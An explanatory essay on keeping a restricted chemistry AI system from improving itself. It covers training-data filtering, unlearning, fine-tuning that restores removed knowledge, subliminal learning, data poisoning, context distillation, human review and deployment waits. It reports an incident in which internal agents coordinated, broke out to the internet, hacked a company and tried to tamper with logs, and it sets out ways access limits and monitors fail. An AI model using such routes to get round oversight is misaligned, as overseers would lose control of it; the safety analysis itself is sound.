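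In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first removed documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched the training data for those terms with a simple program. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of the terms to need further checking.

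The stricter of the two filters removed every document the search flagged. The weaker filter did the same for the main part of training, but in the final stage a small classifier checked the flagged documents and kept about half of them. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computation used in training.

It was hard to test whether a model was ignorant. The standard test gives four possible answers to each question, so guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model judged each answer separately, and filtered models scored about as well as chance on it. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of the same project, reports that the stricter filter slightly reduced general knowledge and the weaker filter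 caused no notable loss.

Removing whole documents can discard useful text, since an article may contain only one unwanted paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights, aiming to withhold medicine while keeping the neighbouring subject of biology.

They measured how much filtering slowed learning. If a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model given a tenth of the training, filtering has slowed learning tenfold. For their largest models, removing documents slowed learning about 30-fold, and removing tokens slowed it more than 7,000-fold. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on medical exam questions and lost a little ability in biology. Both methods worked better on larger models, so the results may not be limited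 to small ones.

Rathi and Radford also recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from short fragments in some of the English documents it was trained on. A chemistry system could likewise learn some machine learning from the methods sections of chemistry papers, even if its developers had removed every machine learning textbook from its training data.

Filtering works less well on tendencies than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues contrast their results with attempts to reduce toxicity by filtering, which have sometimes made models easier to manipulate. They suspect that filtering works when an ability requires precise facts from a small share of the training documents. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering also seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Machine learning is a broad domain that requires precise facts, but its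 share of recent scientific text isn't small. Its overlap with statistics also makes it hard to decide what to remove.

### Unlearning

Unlearning appeals to developers who already have a trained model and don't want to pay for another. Most methods adjust the weights to minimise a sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

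The first term is low when the model does badly on text about the unwanted subject, and the second is low when it still does well on everything else. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. In the simplest method, gradient ascent, the first term is the ordinary training error with its sign reversed, so training makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. Other methods scramble the model's hidden states when the subject comes up.

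*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists what a good test of unlearning should cover. A tester should rephrase the questions, check that the model's other abilities are intact, try to extract the knowledge with hostile prompts, and fine-tune the model briefly to see how quickly the knowledge comes back.

Unlearning usually fails this last test. O'Brien and colleagues found that earlier methods typically stopped working within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, often far fewer. Circuit breaking, one of the best, soon failed even when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which taught it nothing about weapons, so the knowledge had evidently still been in the weights. Their filtered models didn't regain the knowledge under the same treatment. These models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of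 the removed kind of text, more than ten times the resistance of the unlearning methods.

Filtering's advantage over unlearning isn't always that large. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as much text after token filtering as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined the two approaches. They filtered medical text out of the training data and periodically took gradient ascent steps on medical text during training. A model with 1 billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. This is the strongest resistance relative to filtering so far, but it has been shown only for medicine and at a small scale.

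### Restoring knowledge through training

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets a high standard for removal, under which restoring an ability should take about as much effort as creating it in a model that never had it. A model trained on perfectly filtered data meets this standard automatically. However, creating the ability may take little effort, because the model has already learned language and reasoning from the rest of its training data.

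*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone with suitable data could undo O'Brien and colleagues' filtering for less than $100. The paper also reports an experiment on domain-restricted scientific models, which makes it especially relevant to the chemistry system.

One study tested models with 8 million to 3 billion weights that learn from protein sequences by predicting hidden parts of them. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral sequences but had almost no effect on their predictions for other proteins. The largest model also became clearly worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. But fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this took at most 20 hours on one graphics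 chip, or about $80.

The losses also varied by viral family. The correlation between the largest model's predictions and laboratory measurements fell by an average of 0.12 across 31 data sets on mutations in viral proteins, but by 0.34 for the family that includes HIV and only 0.02 for the family that includes influenza. A similar filter for machine learning could lower a model's average score while leaving it fully able to write a fine-tuning script, so a developer should test the specific skills that matter.

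It also matters who would do the fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues worry about outsiders who download an open-weight model and retrain it. They hope these people will struggle to find data, because the biology test and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to create. Data on machine learning is free in textbooks, papers and software manuals, so anyone who wanted to teach the subject to the chemistry system could do so cheaply.

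To fine-tune itself on machine learning texts, the system itself would already have to know how to fine-tune a model. Its users are more likely to reintroduce the knowledge. If the laboratory updates the model each month on its latest papers and code, some of that material will be about neural networks, because chemists use them. The updates would need the same filter as the original training data.

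### Evidence on machine learning itself

No published experiment seems to have withheld machine learning knowledge from a model and then tested whether it could modify itself. The evidence comes from biology, medicine and the other subjects researchers have used as stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) comes closest to restricting machine learning knowledge. It describes a keyword filter that removed text about AI from a model's training data, to find out whether training on such text affects how models behave. The filter flagged 9.3% of the documents in the main part of training. Its designers made it overly broad so that very little text about AI would get through. Models trained on the filtered data did about as well as the others on tests of general ability.

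This result suggests that developers can remove a lot of text without doing much harm to a model's abilities, and it weakens the objection that a model needs machine learning papers to reason well. But the filter targeted discussion of AI systems, much of which contains no technical knowledge, and it might have missed a tutorial on gradient descent that never mentions AI. The experiment tested alignment, so it doesn't show whether the filtered models were worse at training or editing a model.

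Machine learning documents may be harder to filter out than biology documents. A list of unusual terms works well for pathogens, because few other documents mention those terms. Many common machine learning terms are ordinary words, such as "training", "weights", "model" and "layer", and chemists use at least two of these in other senses. Filtering would therefore need a classifier that uses the surrounding text and can handle computer code as well as prose.

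### Documents, search tools and installed software

A developer who overcame these difficulties would have a model that knew little about machine learning at the start of each task, but the model could still learn about it by reading. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models 1,000 multiple-choice questions on the removed subject, each with the summary of a research paper that contained the answer. Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well.

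Circuit breaking prevented models from using the supplied text, so applying it to a filtered model gave better protection than either method alone. But when O'Brien and colleagues both fine-tuned a model and supplied the text, no combination of defences worked.

Answering a question from a paragraph that contains the answer is much easier than retraining a model from a manual. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, the three smaller models failed to repair themselves even with instructions and ready-made tools. Documents will therefore most help a system that is already good at programming and long technical jobs, and a useful research system has to be good at both.

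Search tools let the system find the documents itself. O'Brien and colleagues play down this problem for weapons, because a person who could give the model a search tool could search directly and would gain little from the model. This argument doesn't apply to self-modification, where the risk is that the system itself will use what it finds.

The laboratory could limit searches to an approved collection of chemistry papers, but it would also need to filter that collection, because chemistry journals publish many articles on neural networks, including the networks' settings and links to their code. If the scaffold lets the system consult a general-purpose language model, that model could explain anything the filter had removed.

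The system may not even need a search tool. The chemistry laboratory's machines already have software installed for training the networks that predict atomic forces. Python, the language most such systems would write in, has a built-in help function that displays the documentation of any installed library, and the library's source code is usually on the same disk. If the system's file permissions let it read those files, it can learn the names and conventions that nobody could deduce, so restricting its knowledge depends on restricting its access to the files.

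*Introducing talkie* (2026) shows that a model with no knowledge of programming can write some Python functions after seeing a few examples. The model, talkie, has 13 billion weights and was trained only on text published before 1931, which contained no computer programs. Its developers showed it some Python functions and asked it to write others, and it solved some of the problems when given 100 attempts at each. In one case it was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This is much simpler than writing training software.

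### Rediscovery by reasoning and experiment

A system with no documents might still work out some of the knowledge it lacks. Barez and colleagues warn that a model can rebuild a removed ability by combining harmless knowledge it still has. In their example, a model that has forgotten how to make a chemical finds another route from other starting materials.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested this in computer science with three open-weight models of 4 to 12 billion weights and 20 well-known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. For each algorithm, they used unlearning to suppress the model's memory of it, then set a programming problem that required a solution as fast as that algorithm. The model could run Python code, and after a failed attempt it got comments from a second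 copy of itself.

Without hints, 9 of the 20 algorithms were not rediscovered by any of the three models. The models mostly rediscovered the simpler algorithms and missed all six that a programming website rates as hardest. The table shows the average share of successful attempts.

| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
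| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

The two stronger models solved every problem at least some of the time when given a step-by-step description in ordinary language, so they could evidently write the programs once they had the idea. The second copy's comments kept a model working on a problem for longer and raised its success rate, but didn't lead it to any algorithm it had never found without them.

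The results could overstate or understate the models' ability to rediscover algorithms. Unlearning leaves traces, so some apparent rediscoveries may be memories. But the first stage of unlearning trained the models to give refusal-like answers to questions about the algorithm, and some of that behavior may have carried over to the programming problems. Zhao and colleagues kept those problems out of the unlearning data to avoid this. The models were also small, and a frontier model would probably rediscover more.

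If the results carry over, withholding an idea restricts a system more than withholding the details, as long as nobody describes the idea to it. Machine learning would therefore be hard to withhold from a chemistry system, because the central idea of training is already part of chemistry. To find a molecule's stable shape, a program calculates how the energy changes as each atom moves, shifts the atoms in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Training follows much the same procedure, but adjusts weights to lower error. A system that knew the chemistry procedure well could plausibly work out training if it also knew that a model consists of adjustable numbers.

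For a simple repair, it might not have to understand even that much, as Ling and colleagues' small model showed with its near-random edits.

### The cost to a system that writes scientific code

Existing tests measure general knowledge and neighbouring subjects, but seldom the work a laboratory would want. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved whether filtering one domain can substantially affect abilities in another. For a chemistry system, the answer depends largely on how the system writes code.

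The system could probably still write much of the code, because it can set up a quantum-mechanical calculation, submit it and plot the results without knowing what a language model is. But it would be much less help with the neural networks that predict atomic forces. It might also be worse at fitting curves to measurements or choosing the next experiment, if the filter removed too much of the mathematics that these tasks share with machine learning. If the developers removed whole documents, the system would also lose the chemistry in every paper that used a neural network. Removing only the tokens about machine learning would keep most of that chemistry, but it requires a more elaborate classifier.

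There is some evidence that developers can remove one part of programming and keep the rest. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add small modules to each layer of a model, one for each subject they may want to remove. The layer's output is the sum of a main part, which is always on, and whichever modules are switched on:

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i \ge 2} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

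Here $E_1$ is the main part, and $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. During training, text on virology always updates the virology module and only sometimes the main part, so most of what the model learns about virology ends up in the module. Switching the module off then has nearly the same effect as filtering virology out of the training data.

One of the four subjects tested was code in Lisp, an old and now uncommon programming language. With the Lisp module off, the model did poorly on Lisp but nearly as well as before on its general material, which included code in other languages. Machine learning code would be harder to separate, because chemists write it in the same language as their other programs and often in the same file.

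The method would let a laboratory train one model and give its machine learning specialists a version with the module on. Training five versions this way took a fifth as much compute as filtering the data five times. However, if the laboratory only switches the module off for everyone else, the knowledge is still in the weight files, and a system with access to the setting could turn the module back on. To get the main advantage of withholding knowledge, the laboratory would have to delete the module from the copy it uses.

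Drexler's specialists suggest a less demanding compromise for the force networks. A separate program could accept a set of atomic structures with their energies, train a network of a fixed design, and return only the predicted forces. The chemistry system could use the program without knowing how it works, as many chemists do. The program would do little to help a chemist who wanted to invent a better kind of network.

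## Improvement that passes through people and training data

Suppose the laboratory has restricted its chemistry system's access as fully as it can. The system can't write to its weights, its scaffold or the training pipeline, and it can't start a training job. It still produces code, reports and advice, and the people who read them can change the weights, scaffold and pipeline.

An improvement could pass through people and training data like this. The system's simulations keep failing on large crystals, and a researcher asks it why. It answers that its instructions lead it to choose overly coarse settings, and suggests new wording. The researcher tries the wording, likes the results and installs it. At the end of the month, a colleague adds the successful simulations to the training data and trains an updated model. The new model makes fewer mistakes, so its next suggestions are better.

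The system never had write access, and everyone who made a change had a good reason for it. Strictly speaking, this isn't self-modification, because people made all the changes. How much that matters depends on whether they would have rejected a bad suggestion. If a researcher installs whatever the system proposes, the system effectively has the researcher's access.

### Recursive improvement without a self-modifying agent

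In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that AI is most likely to improve recursively in this indirect way. AI research consists of tasks such as writing code, preparing data and running experiments. As AI systems automate more of these tasks, each advance speeds up the work that leads to the next. The improvement happens across a whole technology, and no single system has to rewrite itself.

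AI programs can improve each other without being able to change their own code. For example, developers can use data cleaned by one program to train a better software-writing program, then use that program to write a better data cleaner. Drexler calls such programs AI services and expects them eventually to cover every kind of task, including developing new services.

Drexler also argues that any technique an agent could use to improve itself would speed up ordinary AI research first, because such techniques are not specific to agents. By the time anyone could easily build a strongly self-modifying agent, extremely capable AI services would already exist and there would be little need for the agent. The experiments with self-editing scaffolds are some evidence against this, since researchers evidently find such agents useful. But those agents are small research projects, while the leading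 laboratories already use AI throughout their development work.

Drexler finds the prospect partly reassuring, because people can direct and monitor separate services more easily than a single opaque agent. It is less reassuring for a developer who relies on access restrictions, because locking the chemistry system's weights keeps that system as its developers tested it but has no effect on the better model that people build with that system's help.

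### How far this has gone

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to its main codebase by May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it counts lines and ignores quality. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the best Claude model as without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

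Claude is strongest when someone else has set the goal. As a test, Anthropic has each new Claude model speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs wouldn't speed up nearly this much.

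OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a similar change. The company announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. These figures measure effort rather than results, so time an agent spends on a bad idea still counts. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

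Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind has called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors, which is the kind of improvement Drexler describes.

All of these figures come from companies describing themselves. The best outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an 11-week study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate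 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. AI is probably speeding up AI development at Anthropic, but nobody outside the company can say with much confidence by how much.

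### What people still decide

People at both companies still choose the direction of research. At OpenAI, they set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning makes up a very small part of what OpenAI's agents write. Over six months, people also had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

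Anthropic likewise reports that Claude is much weaker at choosing goals than at pursuing them. In one project, teams of Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

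Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement about what to do next. It deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an investigation in an unhelpful direction, and showed Claude only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. The selection of moments favoured Claude, however. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, that copy preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20% of the time. The agent that Lim and colleagues studied had a similar weakness, since it switched to a better strategy only when the researchers chose one.

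These remaining decisions give people real power, provided they understand what they are deciding. One Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and they realise they have "no idea what I've been up to anymore". Code review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can be merged. Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. But it also means that Claude checks code that Claude wrote, some of which will help to train the next Claude.

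### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training data gives a system a less visible way to influence its successor than a proposed code change, which people can read. Developers now routinely train models on text that other models wrote. In the simplest version, a model answers many questions, a program keeps the correct answers, and developers train the model on them. The model needs no access to the training pipeline, because its developers add its output to the training data themselves.

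In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* that such data can carry traits that aren't visible in its content. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls, and then had it continue lists of numbers. A program removed every answer that contained anything but numbers in the expected format. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

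Harmful traits also passed from teacher models, which write the training data, to the student models trained on it. One teacher had become broadly harmful after training on insecure computer code. The researchers filtered its number lists and also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining data gave harmful answers to about 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for a control student. Neither people nor AI classifiers could reliably detect the trait by inspecting the data.

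The effect depends on the teacher and the student sharing the same base model, or very similar ones. A short calculation shows why. Suppose both start from the same weights, and a small change $d_T$ has given the teacher its trait. The student then learns to imitate the teacher's outputs on some inputs $x$. For small changes, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by $J_x d_T$, where $J_x$ is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. One step of training, with step size $\eta$, moves the student's weights by

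$$d_S = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[J_x^{\top}J_x\right]d_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d_S\cdot d_T = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\lVert J_x d_T\rVert^2\right] \ge 0.$$

The last expression is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. For example, a model might have only two weights, with outputs on number lists that depend on their sum. If the teacher's change was $(1, 0)$, the student moves in the direction $(1, 1)$, which includes the teacher's change and an equal change to the second weight. The argument fails if the student has a different base model, because its weights don't correspond to the teacher's.

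The calculation covers one small step and doesn't predict which traits will pass on or how strongly. The animal preferences are also simple, and the experiments used data from a single teacher, while developers normally mix many sources. Still, Cloud and colleagues found that an ability can pass on too, at least in a very small network. Their student trained only on images of random noise and on outputs unrelated to digits, yet it learned to recognise more than half of a set of handwritten digits, where guessing would get a tenth.

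Suppose the chemistry laboratory suspects that a monthly update has gone wrong, so it restores the original weights and retrains the model on the past year's reports, many of which the faulty version wrote. Both versions share the same base, so the reports could bring back some of the fault even if every sentence in them is correct. The laboratory would be safer training on instrument readings, or on text from a model with a different base. It would also need to label each document with the version that wrote it, because it couldn't tell later from the text.

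Subliminal learning doesn't require machine learning knowledge. The teachers in these experiments wrote lists of numbers and did nothing deliberate to influence a student. A system that knew nothing about training and had no write access could pass on a trait just as well. But it would pass on whatever traits it already had, and these would improve the next model only by chance. Improvement needs someone or something to select the good outputs, and in a laboratory the researchers do that whenever they decide which results to keep.

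### A few hundred documents

A 2025 study by Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute casts doubt on the idea that a system's output would have little influence on the next model if it made up only a tiny part of the training data. The researchers studied data poisoning, in which someone adds documents to training data to give a model a hidden behaviour. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

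Poisoning worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not reliably with 100. The number needed stayed about the same even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. If success had depended on the poisoned share of the text, the largest model would have needed over 5,000 documents to match the effect of 250 on the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

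Producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, and nobody knows whether the same number of documents would be enough for a complicated one or for models the size of current leading systems. The researchers also designed their documents to poison the model, whereas a chemistry system that writes ten honest reports a day will produce 250 in under a month without poisoning anything. The finding matters more if a system, or somebody using it, is trying to influence the next model. It means developers can't assume a source of data is harmless just because it is small.

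### Instructions that become weights

A system can also affect weights by editing its instructions or notes. Restoring the old file normally undoes a bad edit, but if developers have already trained a model on what the system wrote while following that edit, restoring the file doesn't undo the effect on the model's weights.

The technique is called context distillation, and Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic described it in 2021. They started with a model that behaved well when a long set of example conversations came before each request, and trained it to behave the same way without them. For an instruction $c$ and a range of tasks $x$, the training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

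$$\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{old}}(\,\cdot \mid c, x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $p_{\text{old}}$ is the old model's probability distribution over answers when it is given the instruction, and $p_\theta$ is the new model's when it is given only the task. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is zero if they match, in which case the new model behaves as if the instruction were always there.

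Developers deliberately use training to make a model keep following instructions it can no longer see. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) describes having a model answer requests with the company's safety rules in view, then training on those answers with the rules removed. The same thing can happen by accident. Suppose the system in the chemistry laboratory, which is allowed to keep its own notes, writes that researchers dislike long warnings and then leaves most safety warnings out of its synthesis plans. At the end of the month, staff select the plans that worked and train the next version on them, without the notes. The new model learns to omit the warnings, and deleting the line from the notes won't restore them.

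The laboratory had made the weights read-only and left only the notes writable, but once it trained on the system's output, what was in the notes could change the weights. The owl experiment is an extreme case of this, because the teacher's preference came from an instruction and reached the student's weights through lists of numbers.

A fairly easy precaution is to save, with each piece of training data, the notes and instructions that were in force when the system produced it. Staff can then leave out anything produced under a note they have since rejected. They could also regenerate the answers under approved instructions, which takes more compute but doesn't require anyone to spot the bad note's influence in a finished plan.

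### Human review as a restriction

If improvement has to pass through people, they can block it. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) propose making co-improvement, in which people and AI do research together, the goal of AI research. Developers would stop trying to remove people from the loop and instead build AI that is good at working with them on research, from choosing problems to analysing errors.

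Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta, argue that improving AI through joint research between people and AI would be faster and safer than autonomous self-improvement. It would be faster because people and AI are currently good at different things. Major advances in AI took researchers great effort and many dead ends, so better joint research should bring the next one sooner. It would be safer because people could steer at every step, while an autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal. They recommend developing benchmarks for collaboration and training models to do well on them, as developers already do for coding.

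Their paper is a position statement with no experiments. Evidence since then supports the claim about speed for now, because people still seem to be better than AI at choosing research directions. The claim might not hold for long if Claude's judgement keeps improving. Co-improvement also doesn't limit how capable AI becomes. If it succeeds, Weston and Foerster expect it to end in a superintelligent system that can improve itself, and they hope that people will have guided it well by then.

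Competition will put pressure on the human part of the loop. Anthropic refers to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If people do a share $h$ of the work at their old speed, and AI does the rest $s$ times as fast, then

$$\text{overall speedup} = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}.$$

If people do 10% of the work and AI does the rest 8 times as fast as people would, the whole process runs 4.7 times as fast. Cutting the human share to 5% raises the speedup to 5.9. If AI is 100 times as fast, the same cut raises the speedup from 9.2 to 16.8. So the faster AI gets, the more speed a company gains by removing human review, and the further a company that keeps it falls behind one that doesn't.

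Drexler suggests easing this conflict by separating participation in research from guidance and monitoring. Requiring people to approve each step slows the work down, but they can set the goals and watch the results from outside the main loop, so basic research could move quickly without giving up safety. This probably works for problems that show up in the results, but it works less well for a trait hidden in training data, which people may discover only after several more models have learned it.

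The chemistry laboratory isn't in this race, so its staff can spend several days reviewing each monthly update. Their review can be a real restriction as long as they test the trained model as well as read the proposed change.

### A wait before the next model

Developers can also slow the loop without reviewing every step. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a federal law for frontier AI that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Developers would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. The recommended wait is 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

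Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait that long before using it for research on improving future models, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the wait may grow longer. Safety and security work is exempt, according to Parekh's newsletter essay *AI* (2026).

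During the wait, research continues with the older model. If the new model would have made research $s$ times as fast, then a wait of $w$ days achieves what the new model could have done in $w/s$ days. The delay is therefore

$$w\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right).$$

| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old one | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
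|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

Waiting sacrifices little while each model is only a modest improvement on the last, and it has the most effect when progress is about to accelerate out of control. It also limits how often one model can help build the next, to at most 26 times a year with a 14-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. Anthropic's own wait is therefore a weak limit. Its separate decision to delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks will probably slow the company more this winter.

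The wait restricts access for a research organisation as well as for a model. It doesn't depend on anyone judging what the model knows, and it gives testers time to find a fault before it can spread. To be effective, it should cover training data as well as code, since a new model could influence its successor by writing text that the successor is trained on. The exemption for safety work could become a loophole, because the same experiment may make a model both safer and more capable.

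Developers can also shift their effort to other models. In August 2026 OpenAI moved its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it had critical cyberattack capabilities. The following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the amount allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the reduction. A company waiting to use its newest model would presumably shift work to the previous one, which at Anthropic already writes most of the code.

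## How knowledge and access combine in a restricted research system

If the chemistry laboratory can enforce only one restriction well, it should restrict access. A system that could write to its own weights and read the software around them could probably learn enough machine learning to change itself. Knowing machine learning would help it much less in getting write access. Restricting knowledge matters more for limiting how far an improvement could go.

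### When both restrictions fail

To improve its own weights without help from people, the system needs write access and know-how. Let $A$ be the event that it obtains write access despite the restriction, and $K$ the event that it has the know-how, whether from training, reading or trial and error. The chance of both is

$$P(A \text{ and } K) = P(A) \times P(K \mid A)$$

The last factor is the chance that the system has the know-how when it has access. A test on a locked-down system instead measures $P(K)$, which may be much lower. The percentages below are invented for illustration. The last two columns each give the risk if the laboratory used only one of the restrictions.

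| Illustration | Calculation | Both restrictions | Access restriction only | Knowledge restriction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failures are independent | 10% × 10% | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Access usually brings the know-how with it | 10% × 90% | 9% | 10% | 90% |
| Know-how helps the system get access | 10% × 50% | 5% | 50% | 10% |

(The last row starts from know-how, which fails 10% of the time and then makes access 50% likely. Multiplying in that order gives the same joint probability.)

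Knowledge and access are plausibly independent when a model trained on filtered data runs on a server with no training software, manuals or search tool. If a technician forgets to set a file permission on that server, the system gains access but no new knowledge of machine learning.

Most working research systems, like the chemistry laboratory, are closer to the second row, because an account that can write to the weights can usually also read the settings file next to them, the training library and its documentation. In this row, the risk is 90% with only knowledge restricted, 10% with only access restricted and 9% with both, so restricting knowledge adds little once access is restricted.

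The third row fits a general-purpose agent that is good at finding flaws in software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident with about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents, which were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The table suggests that limiting know-how would help most with agents like these. But the relevant know-how is skill at breaking into computers, and removing machine learning papers from the training data would leave most of it in place.

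A single decision can also remove both restrictions. If the laboratory replaces its filtered chemistry model with a general-purpose one and installs it on an old server with loose permissions, the new system has both the knowledge and the access from the start.

The calculation covers one installation, but a developer might supply the same filtered model to 100 laboratories. Every copy would then share any gap in the filter, while each laboratory would make its own mistakes with permissions. With the figures from the first row, there is a 90% chance that no laboratory ends up with a self-improving system and a 10% chance that about ten of them do. If all the failures were independent, the chance of at least one case would be 63%, but as many as ten cases would be very unlikely.

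All of this concerns improvement. Harmful self-modification needs no know-how, so its risk depends mainly on $P(A)$, and ignorance could even increase it.

### Four versions of the chemistry system

| The system has | Remaining route to improvement | What would reduce the risk most |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning knowledge and write access | It retrains or edits its own model | Removing write access |
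| Knowledge without access | Staff adopt its advice and code | Independent tests before staff install a change |
| Access without knowledge | It reads the documentation, or tries changes and keeps what works | Removing write access |
| Neither | Staff train the next version on its results | Tests of the new version, and records of where its training data came from |

A system with both knowledge and access needs only an ordinary reason to change itself. If a chemist complains that it keeps getting the spacing between atoms wrong, for example, retraining is a sensible response. The laboratory could remove the access that afternoon by locking the files, but removing the knowledge would take a new model, because a trained one tends to recover what it has unlearned.

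Knowledge without access is probably the best arrangement for a laboratory that trains its own networks to predict atomic forces. The AI system can write the training code, and staff can run it. The system's knowledge will also improve its advice about its own scaffold, giving staff more reason to follow that advice. Removing the knowledge would reduce the number of such suggestions, but staff could get similar ones from any general-purpose chatbot. Testing each change makes more sense, preferably with a tester who didn't request the change.

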